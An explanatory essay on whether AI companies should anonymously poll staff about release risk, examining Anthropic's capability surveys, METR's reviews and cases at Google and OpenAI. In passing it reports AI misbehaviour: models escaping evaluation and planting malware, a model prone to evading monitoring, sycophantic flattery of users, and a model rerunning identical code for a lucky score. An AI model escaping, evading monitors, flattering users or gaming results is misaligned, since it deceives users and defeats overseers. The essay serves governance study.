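# Anonymous staff polls on risk before an AI company releases a frontier model

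## What is decided before a release, and what a staff poll could add

In a staff poll on release risk, a company asks its employees the same questions about the danger of a planned AI release and collects their answers before its leaders decide whether to go ahead. Companies that build the most capable AI models already test them before release and write up the results for executives and committees. A poll would add the judgement of the people who trained the model, tested it and built its safeguards, most of whom never attend the meeting where the decision is made.

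### Frontier models and release decisions

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. California's frontier AI law sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training, while the companies' own policies focus more on what a model can do. The dangers these policies cover include help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale hacking, AI that speeds up AI research beyond anyone's ability to check it, and models that act against their developers' wishes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a published policy on severe risks. Nine of these policies include conditions for halting a deployment.

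A release decision is whether to make a model available, either to outside users or for wide use inside the company. Employees often give a new model access to code, computers and experiments before any customer has seen it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore covers agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) used only inside the company, if they are a substantial step up in capability. It also covers big changes to a model already in use, such as publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages.

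A staff poll timed to a model's public launch would come too late for harm that occurs during internal development or testing. In 2026, models that OpenAI was still evaluating escaped onto the internet and planted malware on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve.

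### Who decides, and on what evidence

The deciders, meaning the executives, officers and board members who make or can stop a release decision, work largely from documents. At OpenAI, staff compile the results of capability tests into one report. If a model is dangerous enough to need special protections, they describe those protections and the remaining risk in a second report. The public gets a system card, which describes the model's tests and the developer's reasons for releasing it. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models and, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), must explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

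Test scores rarely settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI calls its finding on this question a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a decision depends heavily on judgement, it matters more whose judgement the decision-makers hear.

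At Anthropic, a member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. In-house specialists draft each Risk Report and colleagues comment on it. The officer and the chief executive then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release plans. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission. Normally Anthropic only has to notify these two bodies, but both must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that other companies' models create anyway. According to Anthropic's policy history, since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a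 Risk Report, and it approves the choice of reviewers.

OpenAI separates advice from decision more sharply. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reads the test reports and recommends release, further testing or stronger protections. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board may reverse them.

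These rules date from April 2025 and appear to still be in force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to meet Californian and European law, refers to them on deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the same framework to a model with critical hacking ability. However, OpenAI said in August that it would extend the framework.

Neither set of rules gives ordinary employees a say at a fixed point before every release. Anthropic comes closer, because staff comments on a Risk Report go with it to the chief executive, the board and the Trust. But the policy does not specify who comments, in what form, or whether they do so anonymously. Risk Reports also follow a schedule, so Anthropic can release a model between two of them, with a system card and perhaps a separate risk analysis. Anthropic has also surveyed some staff about particular models. OpenAI employees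 may request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, and can raise concerns about how the company follows its framework. But the framework has no step for asking them what they think of a release.

### How a poll differs from its neighbours

Companies already use engagement surveys to find out how employees feel about their managers, their workload and the firm's direction. The results may reveal a general loss of trust in the leadership, but a board cannot learn from them whether the people who tested a particular model expect its safeguards to hold next month.

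A whistleblower hotline is closer in subject, but it depends on somebody choosing to use it. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, offers more than one recipient, promises protection from retaliation and updates the board every quarter. But an engineer who thinks that a release follows every rule and is still too dangerous has no breach to report. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to make informal inquiries, which makes it easier to raise a concern, though the employee must still come forward. When nobody uses a hotline, it is hard to tell whether nobody is worried or nobody dares to call. With a poll, the company knows how many people it asked and how many answered.

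A staff poll is advisory, not binding, so the deciders keep the decision and the responsibility for it. If the answers alone could block a launch, respondents would have reason to shade them towards the outcome they wanted, and an honest estimate of risk would be harder to get. Outside experts are more independent than employees because they have less at stake in the launch. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from within, under protocols that provide for discussions with employees. Such assessors still have less time with the systems than the people who run them every day, and they depend on somebody telling them where to look.

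A poll is anonymous if nobody, including the people who run it, can link an answer to a person. If the people who run it can make that link but promise not to reveal it, the poll is confidential. An employee who doubts the promise will answer a confidential poll much as if their name were on it.

### Why staff knowledge may not reach the deciders

Rank is the most familiar obstacle to raising concerns. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees in several industries and found that 85 percent had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen in a bad light, for example as troublemakers. Forty interviews cannot show how common silence is at an AI company, but this fear is ordinary and can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. A manager who softens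 a concern before passing it on can have the same effect as an employee who says nothing.

Many employees of frontier AI companies also have a financial reason to favor a release, because they hold shares or options whose value can rise after a successful launch. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and TNW put its revenue at a yearly rate of more than $40 billion. Anonymity helps less with this pressure than with the pressure of rank, because respondents whose bosses can't identify them still own the shares and may still prefer to believe that the model is safe.

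Deadlines also make it harder to raise concerns. Some of the most informative tests can only be run on a nearly finished model, when the launch date is already fixed. Someone who finds a problem then has to ask many colleagues to wait, often because of a hunch that would take weeks to check. Frequent releases make this worse. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests partly because it now releases better models more often. A faster schedule also leaves less time for staff to discuss a vague doubt and develop it into an argument.

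People also misread one another. If everyone in a meeting has doubts but keeps quiet, each may take the others' calm for confidence, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards and Firms' Strategic Persistence in Response to Low Firm Performance*, Westphal and Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors of American companies. They found that directors tended to underestimate how far fellow directors shared their concerns about the firm's strategy, and that those who did so were less likely to speak up. Directors have little to fear from a line manager, so protection from bosses would not have solved this problem, but seeing a count of one another's answers might have.

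### What groups leave out of a discussion

A group can overlook facts that its members know, even when nobody has a reason to hide them. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. One candidate was clearly the best on the full set of facts. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, the researchers gave each member all of the best candidate's faults but only a different quarter of that candidate's merits, so the four together still had everything they needed. Researchers call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can see the right answer only when they put their facts together.

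When all members had read everything, 83 percent of groups chose the best candidate, compared with 18 percent when the information was divided among members. Groups kept returning to what everybody already knew and often didn't discuss merits that only one person had read about.

Stasser and Titus later explained part of this with simple probability. Suppose that each of n members mentions any fact they know with probability p. A fact that only one member knows then comes up with probability p, and a fact that all of them know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With four members and p = 0.3, the shared fact has a 76 percent chance of coming up and the unshared fact 30 percent. This gap doesn't require anyone to be afraid or dishonest, because the shared fact has four chances to be mentioned and the unshared fact has one. The finding has also held up well. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden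 Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) pooled 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups with full information.

AI companies divide their knowledge in much the same way. One team knows how the hacking tests went, another knows which safeguard was rushed, and a third has watched the model misbehave in daily use. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and spread the work over existing teams. TNW concluded that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for the different risks all report to its head of safety. TNW also gave an argument for such a change, that it puts risk analysis next to the engineering. The change could plausibly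 bring the people who first see a problem closer to it and also make it harder for anyone to put together what they all see.

Before the discussion in the experiment began, only about a quarter of the students with divided information favoured the best candidate, so averaging their private opinions would have produced the same mistake that the groups made by talking. A poll that collects only a risk score from each employee can fail in the same way, because each score rests on a fragment of the evidence. To uncover a hidden profile, the poll has to ask people what they have seen as well as how worried they are.

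### Unknown dangers, unspoken concerns and overruled concerns

When a release goes wrong, it matters what the staff knew beforehand. Perhaps nobody knew of the danger. Perhaps someone knew but did not tell the people deciding on the release (an unspoken concern), or told them and they went ahead anyway (an overruled concern).

A poll can do little about a danger that nobody has noticed. According to TNW, the escape of OpenAI's models went on for months before anyone caught it. Employees polled during those months could not have reported a break-in that none of them had seen. Such dangers call for better tests and better monitoring. But employees may know that monitoring is incomplete without knowing of anything it has missed, and a poll could reveal that. OpenAI later explained that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and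 every use of a model with tools. If an engineer had been uneasy about that coverage, a question about weak safeguards could have revealed the concern, while a question about known incidents would not have.

A staff poll is a direct way to find concerns that employees have not raised. The company asks everyone, so nobody has to volunteer. If the poll is anonymous, answering carries less risk, and if the company shares the totals, employees learn whether others share their concerns. How much new information the poll produces depends on how many unspoken concerns exist, which the company cannot know before it asks.

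Decision-makers who have overruled a concern already know about it, but they may not know how many staff share it. They can easily attribute one persistent researcher's objection to temperament. The same objection from 60 of 200 respondents, many of them from other teams, is harder to dismiss, and it gives a board that can reverse the chief executive more reason to ask questions. The 60 may still be wrong, since they may all have relied on the same alarming test result, or the decision-makers may have seen evidence that the staff had not. Before sending out the poll, the company has to decide how much weight such a count should carry in the release decision.

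## How Anthropic has surveyed its staff before releases

Since May 2025, Anthropic has asked small groups of its researchers and engineers what a new Claude model can do, and has published summaries of their answers. This is the closest well-known practice at an AI company to a staff poll before a release. But the published questions are about capability, specifically whether the model could do the work of a junior researcher and how much more productive it makes the people who use it. Anthropic does not report asking these employees whether the safeguards were good enough, whether they had seen anything alarming, or whether the release should go ahead.

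The survey answers still matter for releases, because Anthropic's policy ties safeguards to capability. Anthropic set a threshold at the point where a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, to guard against AI research becoming too fast for people to check. A model that crosses this threshold needs tighter security and a written argument that the model will not cause harm by pursuing goals of its own. The surveys help Anthropic judge whether a model has reached the threshold.

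### The first survey, for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic described its first "internal model use survey" in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. A few members of the technical staff spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. They took notes, kept transcripts and estimated how much more productive it made them. Anthropic also asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. The company reasoned that building a representative set of artificial research tasks could cost more, and work less well, than measuring how the model affected real research at Anthropic.

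Under the card's rule for interpreting the answers, Anthropic would treat the threshold as not reached if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. None of the four researchers thought the model could replace a junior researcher. The card's results do not include their median estimate, so outsiders cannot check the second condition. With four respondents, two affirmative answers would have been enough for the first condition to fail.

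### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, automated tests could no longer show what Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to do, because it scored so well on most of them. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its conclusion about the research threshold "rests primarily on an internal survey of Anthropic staff".

Sixteen members of the technical staff took part. The main question was whether the model had a more than 50 percent chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (grade L4 at Anthropic) within three months. Respondents were to assume improvements in tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep track of long tasks. Earlier surveys had gone only to the heaviest users of Claude, but this time Anthropic also recruited people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance work. It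 said that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. It hoped to survey a wider range of staff in future.

Eleven of the sixteen first answered that a replacement was unlikely within three months. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It had a fair reason to ask, because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. For example, a respondent might consider the model a replacement for a researcher but doubt that it could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to the card, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16.

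This time Anthropic had set no rule in advance. It said only that it would expect a model over the threshold to get many affirmative answers across most or all areas of its research. Under the 2025 rule, it could have reached the same conclusion from the first answers, without any follow-up. Five of sixteen is less than half, and the median respondent reported a productivity gain of 100 percent, or twofold, well below threefold. The comparison is rough because the two surveys did not ask quite the same question.

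The opposite survey result would probably have changed little about the release. Anthropic already had the security that the threshold required. The threshold also required a written argument about the model's goals, which Anthropic decided to produce anyway because it found itself in a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". It planned to publish this document shortly after the launch. The episode therefore can't show whether the company would accept an answer from its staff that got in the way of a launch.

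Anthropic also described the survey result more firmly in its February *Risk Report* (2026) than in the system card. The system card gave both the first answers and the follow-up. In the relevant section of the report, Anthropic left out both and wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It admitted there that the threshold was harder to rule out than for past models, but it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". Someone who read only that section, and not the system card it cites, would not have learned that nearly a third of the respondents had first answered differently.

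### METR's review

METR examined this part of the Risk Report with access to unpublished material, including the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. It published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) in May in two versions. The original covers the Risk Report as Anthropic first published it, and the updated version accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing.

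METR graded each problem as minor, significant or critical. It found no critical ones but treated two weaknesses of the survey as significant in both versions. First, the lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 2 percent chance had to choose the same answer as one who saw a 45 percent chance. Sixteen such answers could come from staff who thought the threshold was very unlikely to be reached or from staff who thought the chance was nearly even. Second, METR doubted that employees can accurately estimate AI's effect on their own work, especially for a model they have hardly used.

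METR considered the framing a minor problem. Anthropic had titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is the company's name for its next level of safeguards) and told respondents at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs into ruling that level out or in. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to stating the purpose, but thought the title and opening might nudge people towards ruling the threshold out. The table could also anchor them on the assumption that the model fell short.

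METR considered the follow-up another minor problem. Anthropic had sent direct messages only to employees whose answers implied more risk, and people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that strong pressure was applied in these cases, although it had seen only summaries. It also considered the sample of sixteen a minor weakness.

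In the original version, METR raised another significant issue. Anthropic had told METR that one of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and "was clearly answering something different". The Risk Report still counted this person among those who did not believe the model met the threshold. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, fifteen participants put the chance below 50 percent and one did not directly answer. METR removed this point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. It also removed a smaller complaint that the Risk Report made respondents' doubts sound slightly stronger than they were by leaving out the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements to scaffolding.

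Anthropic reported a unanimous result, so the one missing answer out of sixteen could make that claim false. The missing answer would hardly matter if Anthropic had reported a majority.

METR's broadest objection would apply even to a perfectly designed survey. The question about drop-in replacements could entirely miss the danger of a model that speeds up AI research dramatically without completely replacing any researcher. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while humans choose the direction.

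METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the Risk Report alone. Much of the evidence that persuaded it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model in February, so that decision depended on the survey more than METR thought was justified.

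The review recommended several changes to future surveys:

- Add an answer close to "very low", such as a chance below 1 percent, or let respondents enter any percentage.
- Ask more people, and report what access they had to the model and for how long.
- Use neutral wording that does not present the survey as a way to rule something out.

METR also suggested that Anthropic track signs of faster progress that don't depend on opinion, such as algorithmic improvements and spending on the different inputs to AI research.

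### Follow-up by name

Anthropic could message the five employees only because it knew who had given which answer, so the survey was not anonymous in the sense used here. It may have been confidential, but neither the system card nor METR's review mentions a promise to keep names from managers or executives.

That also matters for the next survey. Employees who ticked "likely" got a message asking for an explanation, while those who ticked "unlikely" heard nothing more. Even if the exchange was friendly, colleagues who hear of it learn that answering "likely" takes more time. This is probably a small deterrent on a survey about a model's research ability, but it would be a bigger one on a survey about whether the chief executive should delay a launch.

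One-sided follow-up also distorts the count even when nobody feels pressured. Suppose a fifth of the respondents on each side had misread the question. Of the five who predicted a replacement, one would withdraw the answer when asked, leaving four. About two of the eleven who answered "unlikely" would also have switched if asked, bringing the count to six. Anthropic corrected possible mistakes in only one direction, and it does not report checking whether any of the eleven had contradicted themselves, for instance by calling a replacement unlikely while reporting an enormous gain in productivity. Asking all sixteen the same clarifying question would have removed this bias.

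However, some of the five answers did not make sense together, and Anthropic could not easily have found out why without knowing whom to ask. A company that runs an anonymous poll has to prevent more of these misunderstandings before anyone answers.

Anthropic also asked for names in its *Claude at Work Survey*, a study of how employees use AI in their jobs. The form begins by asking for the respondent's name and later asks which team they are on. The survey was not part of a release decision, so it did not depend on staff being candid about risk. Anthropic reported that 132 engineers and researchers took part, which shows that the company can survey far more than sixteen people.

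### Eighteen answers about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic next published survey numbers for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered in April 2026 only to selected partners for defending software against attack. According to the *System Card* (2026), one of 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four more gave the model a 50 percent chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding.

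Anthropic did not follow up with respondents this time. It wrote that the numbers would probably "go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6, but reported them unchanged. This is a more open way to report a survey, since readers can see the answers and discount the company's guess about them. The guess is weak because it extrapolates from a single earlier follow-up, which went only to respondents on one side. The card's short account of the survey also leaves out how Anthropic chose the 18 respondents, how long they had used the model and what answers they could choose from.

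The respondents also reported that the model had trouble managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, checking its work and following instructions. Anthropic concluded that the survey was consistent with the claims that the model was not a drop-in replacement and that it was not about to double the pace of AI progress. The survey can support the first claim, at least as the view of most participants. It is much weaker evidence for the second, which depends on how much a whole company's research speeds up, not on whether the model could replace one junior colleague.

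By then Anthropic had also changed the threshold. Under the new version of its policy, a model would meet the threshold if it could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The survey question was still about entry-level staff. A model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole research staff either, so a clear "no" would have helped show that the model didn't meet the first part of the new threshold. But a few people answered "yes" or "perhaps", which left the first part unresolved, and the question didn't cover the second part.

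Anthropic now based its conclusion mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. The company acknowledged that the grounds for this judgement were hard to show to others, and it published examples of the model's failures to help explain it. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user kept finding factual errors, even after asking it to check its facts. In another, it ran about 160 further experiments on a task, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement.

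Readers learn more about the model from these examples than from the 18 answers. But staff opinion entered the decision mainly through conversations with one official, and nobody outside those conversations can tell how many employees the official heard from, how they were chosen or how many disagreed. A poll with a fixed format would at least record how many employees answered and how many disagreed.

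The survey had little to do with the most important decision about Mythos Preview, which was to hold it back from general release. Anthropic did this because the model could find and exploit flaws in software, and said that its scaling policy had not required the decision. The survey probably also came too late to affect wide use inside the company. Anthropic first made an early version available to its staff on February 24, after a 24-hour review of the model's behavior, and most employees could hardly have judged it in their daily work before then.

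### How little small samples can rule out

A unanimous answer from sixteen people sounds stronger than it is. Suppose that a share q of Anthropic's whole technical staff believes a model meets the threshold, and that the company draws n people at random. The chance that nobody in the sample holds this belief is (1 − q)^n. The highest share that would still produce such a sample at least 5 percent of the time is

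q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 16 this comes to 1 − 0.829, or about 17 percent. Even if all sixteen had answered "unlikely" from the start, the result would still have been consistent, at the usual 95 percent level, with about one in six of the technical staff disagreeing, or roughly 170 people in a staff of 1,000.

The same method gives an upper bound for each of Anthropic's published counts. For the count of five people who expected a replacement, the bound is the share of staff who would have to hold that view for five or fewer such answers to turn up 5 percent of the time.

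| Survey | Respondents who saw a replacement now or within three months | Highest share of all staff compatible with this (95% bound) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 0 of 4 | 53% |
| Opus 4.6, first answers | 5 of 16 | 55% |
| Opus 4.6, as reported after follow-up | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 5 of 18 | 50% |

The bounds assume random samples, which Anthropic did not draw. The first row uses a somewhat different question, about whether the model could already completely automate a junior researcher, and the last row counts people who gave a chance of exactly 50 percent. A biased sample could make the true share higher or lower than these figures, and surveying more of the same kind of people would not correct the bias.

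Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a striking leap in capability over Opus 4.6, but the raw survey counts did not reflect one. The share of respondents who expected a replacement was 31 percent for Opus 4.6, before the follow-up, and 28 percent for Mythos Preview. Respondents' standards may have risen with the models, or the two groups of employees may have done different work. With so few respondents, the result could also be chance.

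A larger sample would reduce sampling error. If nobody in a random sample of 59 expected a replacement, the bound would fall below 5 percent. The same unanimous answer would bring it to about 2 percent with as many respondents as the survey on Claude at work had, and below 1 percent with 299.

How much such a minority matters depends on the question. If 17 percent of the staff think a model could replace a junior researcher, they may have the jobs that are easiest to automate, and Anthropic was looking for agreement across most of its research. But the 17 percent who think a safeguard will fail may include the only people who have tested it. If a sample of sixteen missed them, the people deciding on the release would trust the safeguard too much.

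### What has happened since

Anthropic's later evidence on AI research relies more on measurements. In the system card for Mythos Preview, it introduced a measure of how quickly its models were improving across many tests. In September 2026, it published an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads, along with three other measures of the pace of development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). METR had asked for broadly this kind of evidence in May. It is less clear whether Anthropic has followed METR's advice to offer finer answer options in its surveys, use neutral wording and ask many more people. The Mythos Preview survey doesn't show whether it has, because Anthropic published it in April, two weeks after METR had sent a draft list of its disagreements but before the review came out.

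Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) revises the threshold for automated AI research and includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. METR again examined the part on automated research in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

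METR carried out this review as part of a larger study, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes METR's description of the internal evidence it received, including model training metrics, test scores, forecasts, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and interviews with relevant staff. The description does not mention a staff survey, but it only gives examples. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so any staff opinions among it would be hard for outsiders to weigh.

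METR (2026) also used an interview in its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, along with scores from 212 benchmarks and Anthropic's responses to a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and the controls on it. The interviewee was a member of an Anthropic team that tracks AI research. An interviewer can ask what somebody has seen and follow up at once, which isn't possible with a fixed-answer form. But the company knows who was interviewed, and an interview with one well-placed employee can't show how widely others share a concern.

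The main finding of METR's larger study suggests that the old survey question is outdated. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with AI's contribution to research probably accounting for most of the difference. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Researchers can tell a company a good deal about whether a model could take over a junior colleague's job, but Anthropic could not have learned from that answer how close it was to doubling its pace of progress, which was the gap METR had pointed out in May.

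### Other companies

It is not clear whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI asks its staff comparable questions before a release. None of them is known for publishing such a survey, but a company could easily run one without announcing it. OpenAI's framework, described above, has no step for it. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did let METR look inside their companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Letting outsiders assess part of their internal risk is in some ways a bigger step than asking their own employees.

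Anthropic published its numbers and let METR see the questions, so outsiders can criticize its surveys in ways they couldn't criticize a secret survey at another company. But the surveys cover only what a few employees thought a model could do. Most of the public evidence about what staff think of the risk of releasing a model comes from people who spoke up without being asked.

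## Staff warnings at AI companies, and which of them a poll could have changed

In *AI employees sound alarm* (2026), Mills reported for the news website Axios that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies' strongest unreleased models can ever be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, while others think the companies should stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are.

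An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements, which might slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for one recent model to improve security.

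Two dozen sources are enough to show that the worry is real, but not how common it is. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them, two dozen would be about a quarter of one percent, and some of the sources were outside the companies. They are also not a random sample, since alarmed people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Mills could have found the same two dozen whether 5 percent of the staff were worried or 70 percent.

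This concern has clearly reached executives in some form. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. But if the employees who call the executives out of touch are right, the executives don't know how many of their own staff share the concern, or about which models. A poll could tell them, and could also separate three opinions that are easy to confuse: that a model is too dangerous for the public, that it is too dangerous for wide use inside the company, and that the company should not train a stronger one.

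### Warnings that the deciders heard

In an early and well-documented case, Google asked employees to try its chatbot Bard before launching it in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Alba and Love, 2023), a Bloomberg article, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. It reported that one tester had called Bard a pathological liar and another had written "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues saw.

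Two Google reviewers whose job was to assess the risks recommended blocking the launch, according to the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, 2023). The article's sources said that Jen Gennai, who ran the review group, removed the recommendation from the document and played down the dangers. Gennai responded that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had added risks to the list. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with disclaimers.

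It is fairly certain that the concern about Bard was overruled, not unspoken, since 7,000 people read the message raising it. But if the Times account is right, senior leaders may have received a list of risks without learning that the reviewers wanted to stop the launch, and that recommendation would count as unspoken. If poll results had gone directly to the leaders, they would have seen the recommendation and how many testers agreed with it. They might well have launched anyway, because Google was under heavy pressure from ChatGPT and a reasonable executive could accept the risk of releasing a chatbot that gets facts wrong if it was labelled as an experiment.

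The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was about the time allowed for testing. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024), in the Washington Post article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic dangers into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over harm attributed to the model, alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team.

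Such arguments did reach senior people at OpenAI. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer until September 2024, often had to settle disputes between safety researchers and the commercial side, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI's leaders also set the launch date, so they must have known roughly how little time the testers had. They probably knew of the testers' concern and overruled it, but the evidence that testers objected before the launch comes from anonymous employees and from lawyers suing the company. A poll before the launch would have given the board a record of how many testers thought a week was enough.

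A poll would probably not have prevented the harm in the lawsuit. The plaintiff's lawyers describe a chatbot that kept vulnerable users hooked and could not recognise when they were in crisis, while the rushed tests covered dangers such as help with biological weapons. Another week of those tests would probably not have revealed emotional dependence. As far as public evidence shows, that danger was closer to unknown than known in May 2024.

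A year later, some of OpenAI's testers did notice a closely related problem. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the answers had been "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. OpenAI launched it because of these results and later called this the wrong decision.

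This is the most certain example of an overruled concern, because OpenAI reported it itself. A poll might have changed the outcome. The testers had only a vague feeling to set against favourable statistics. That feeling would have counted for more if the people deciding had known that, say, eight of ten testers shared it, and had read what each of them found odd. But one correct hunch doesn't show how reliable such hunches are. To judge that, OpenAI would also need to know how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

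### Disputes from 2026 that are harder to place

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest danger level in its framework (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Altman said around the same time that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they pursued things their developers did not want. OpenAI had also acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor than earlier models and more inclined to evade monitoring. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why the company had deployed Astra anyway.

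OpenAI's leaders therefore knew of the danger before the release. It is less clear whether employees had asked them not to go ahead, so calling this an overruled concern would be a guess. A company can publicly admit a weakness without knowing how serious its own specialists think it is, so the leaders could still have learned from a poll whether most of the people who study how to monitor models thought the remaining monitoring was good enough.

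In February 2026, KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company had already heard her objection to the plan, but a poll could have shown whether other staff shared it.

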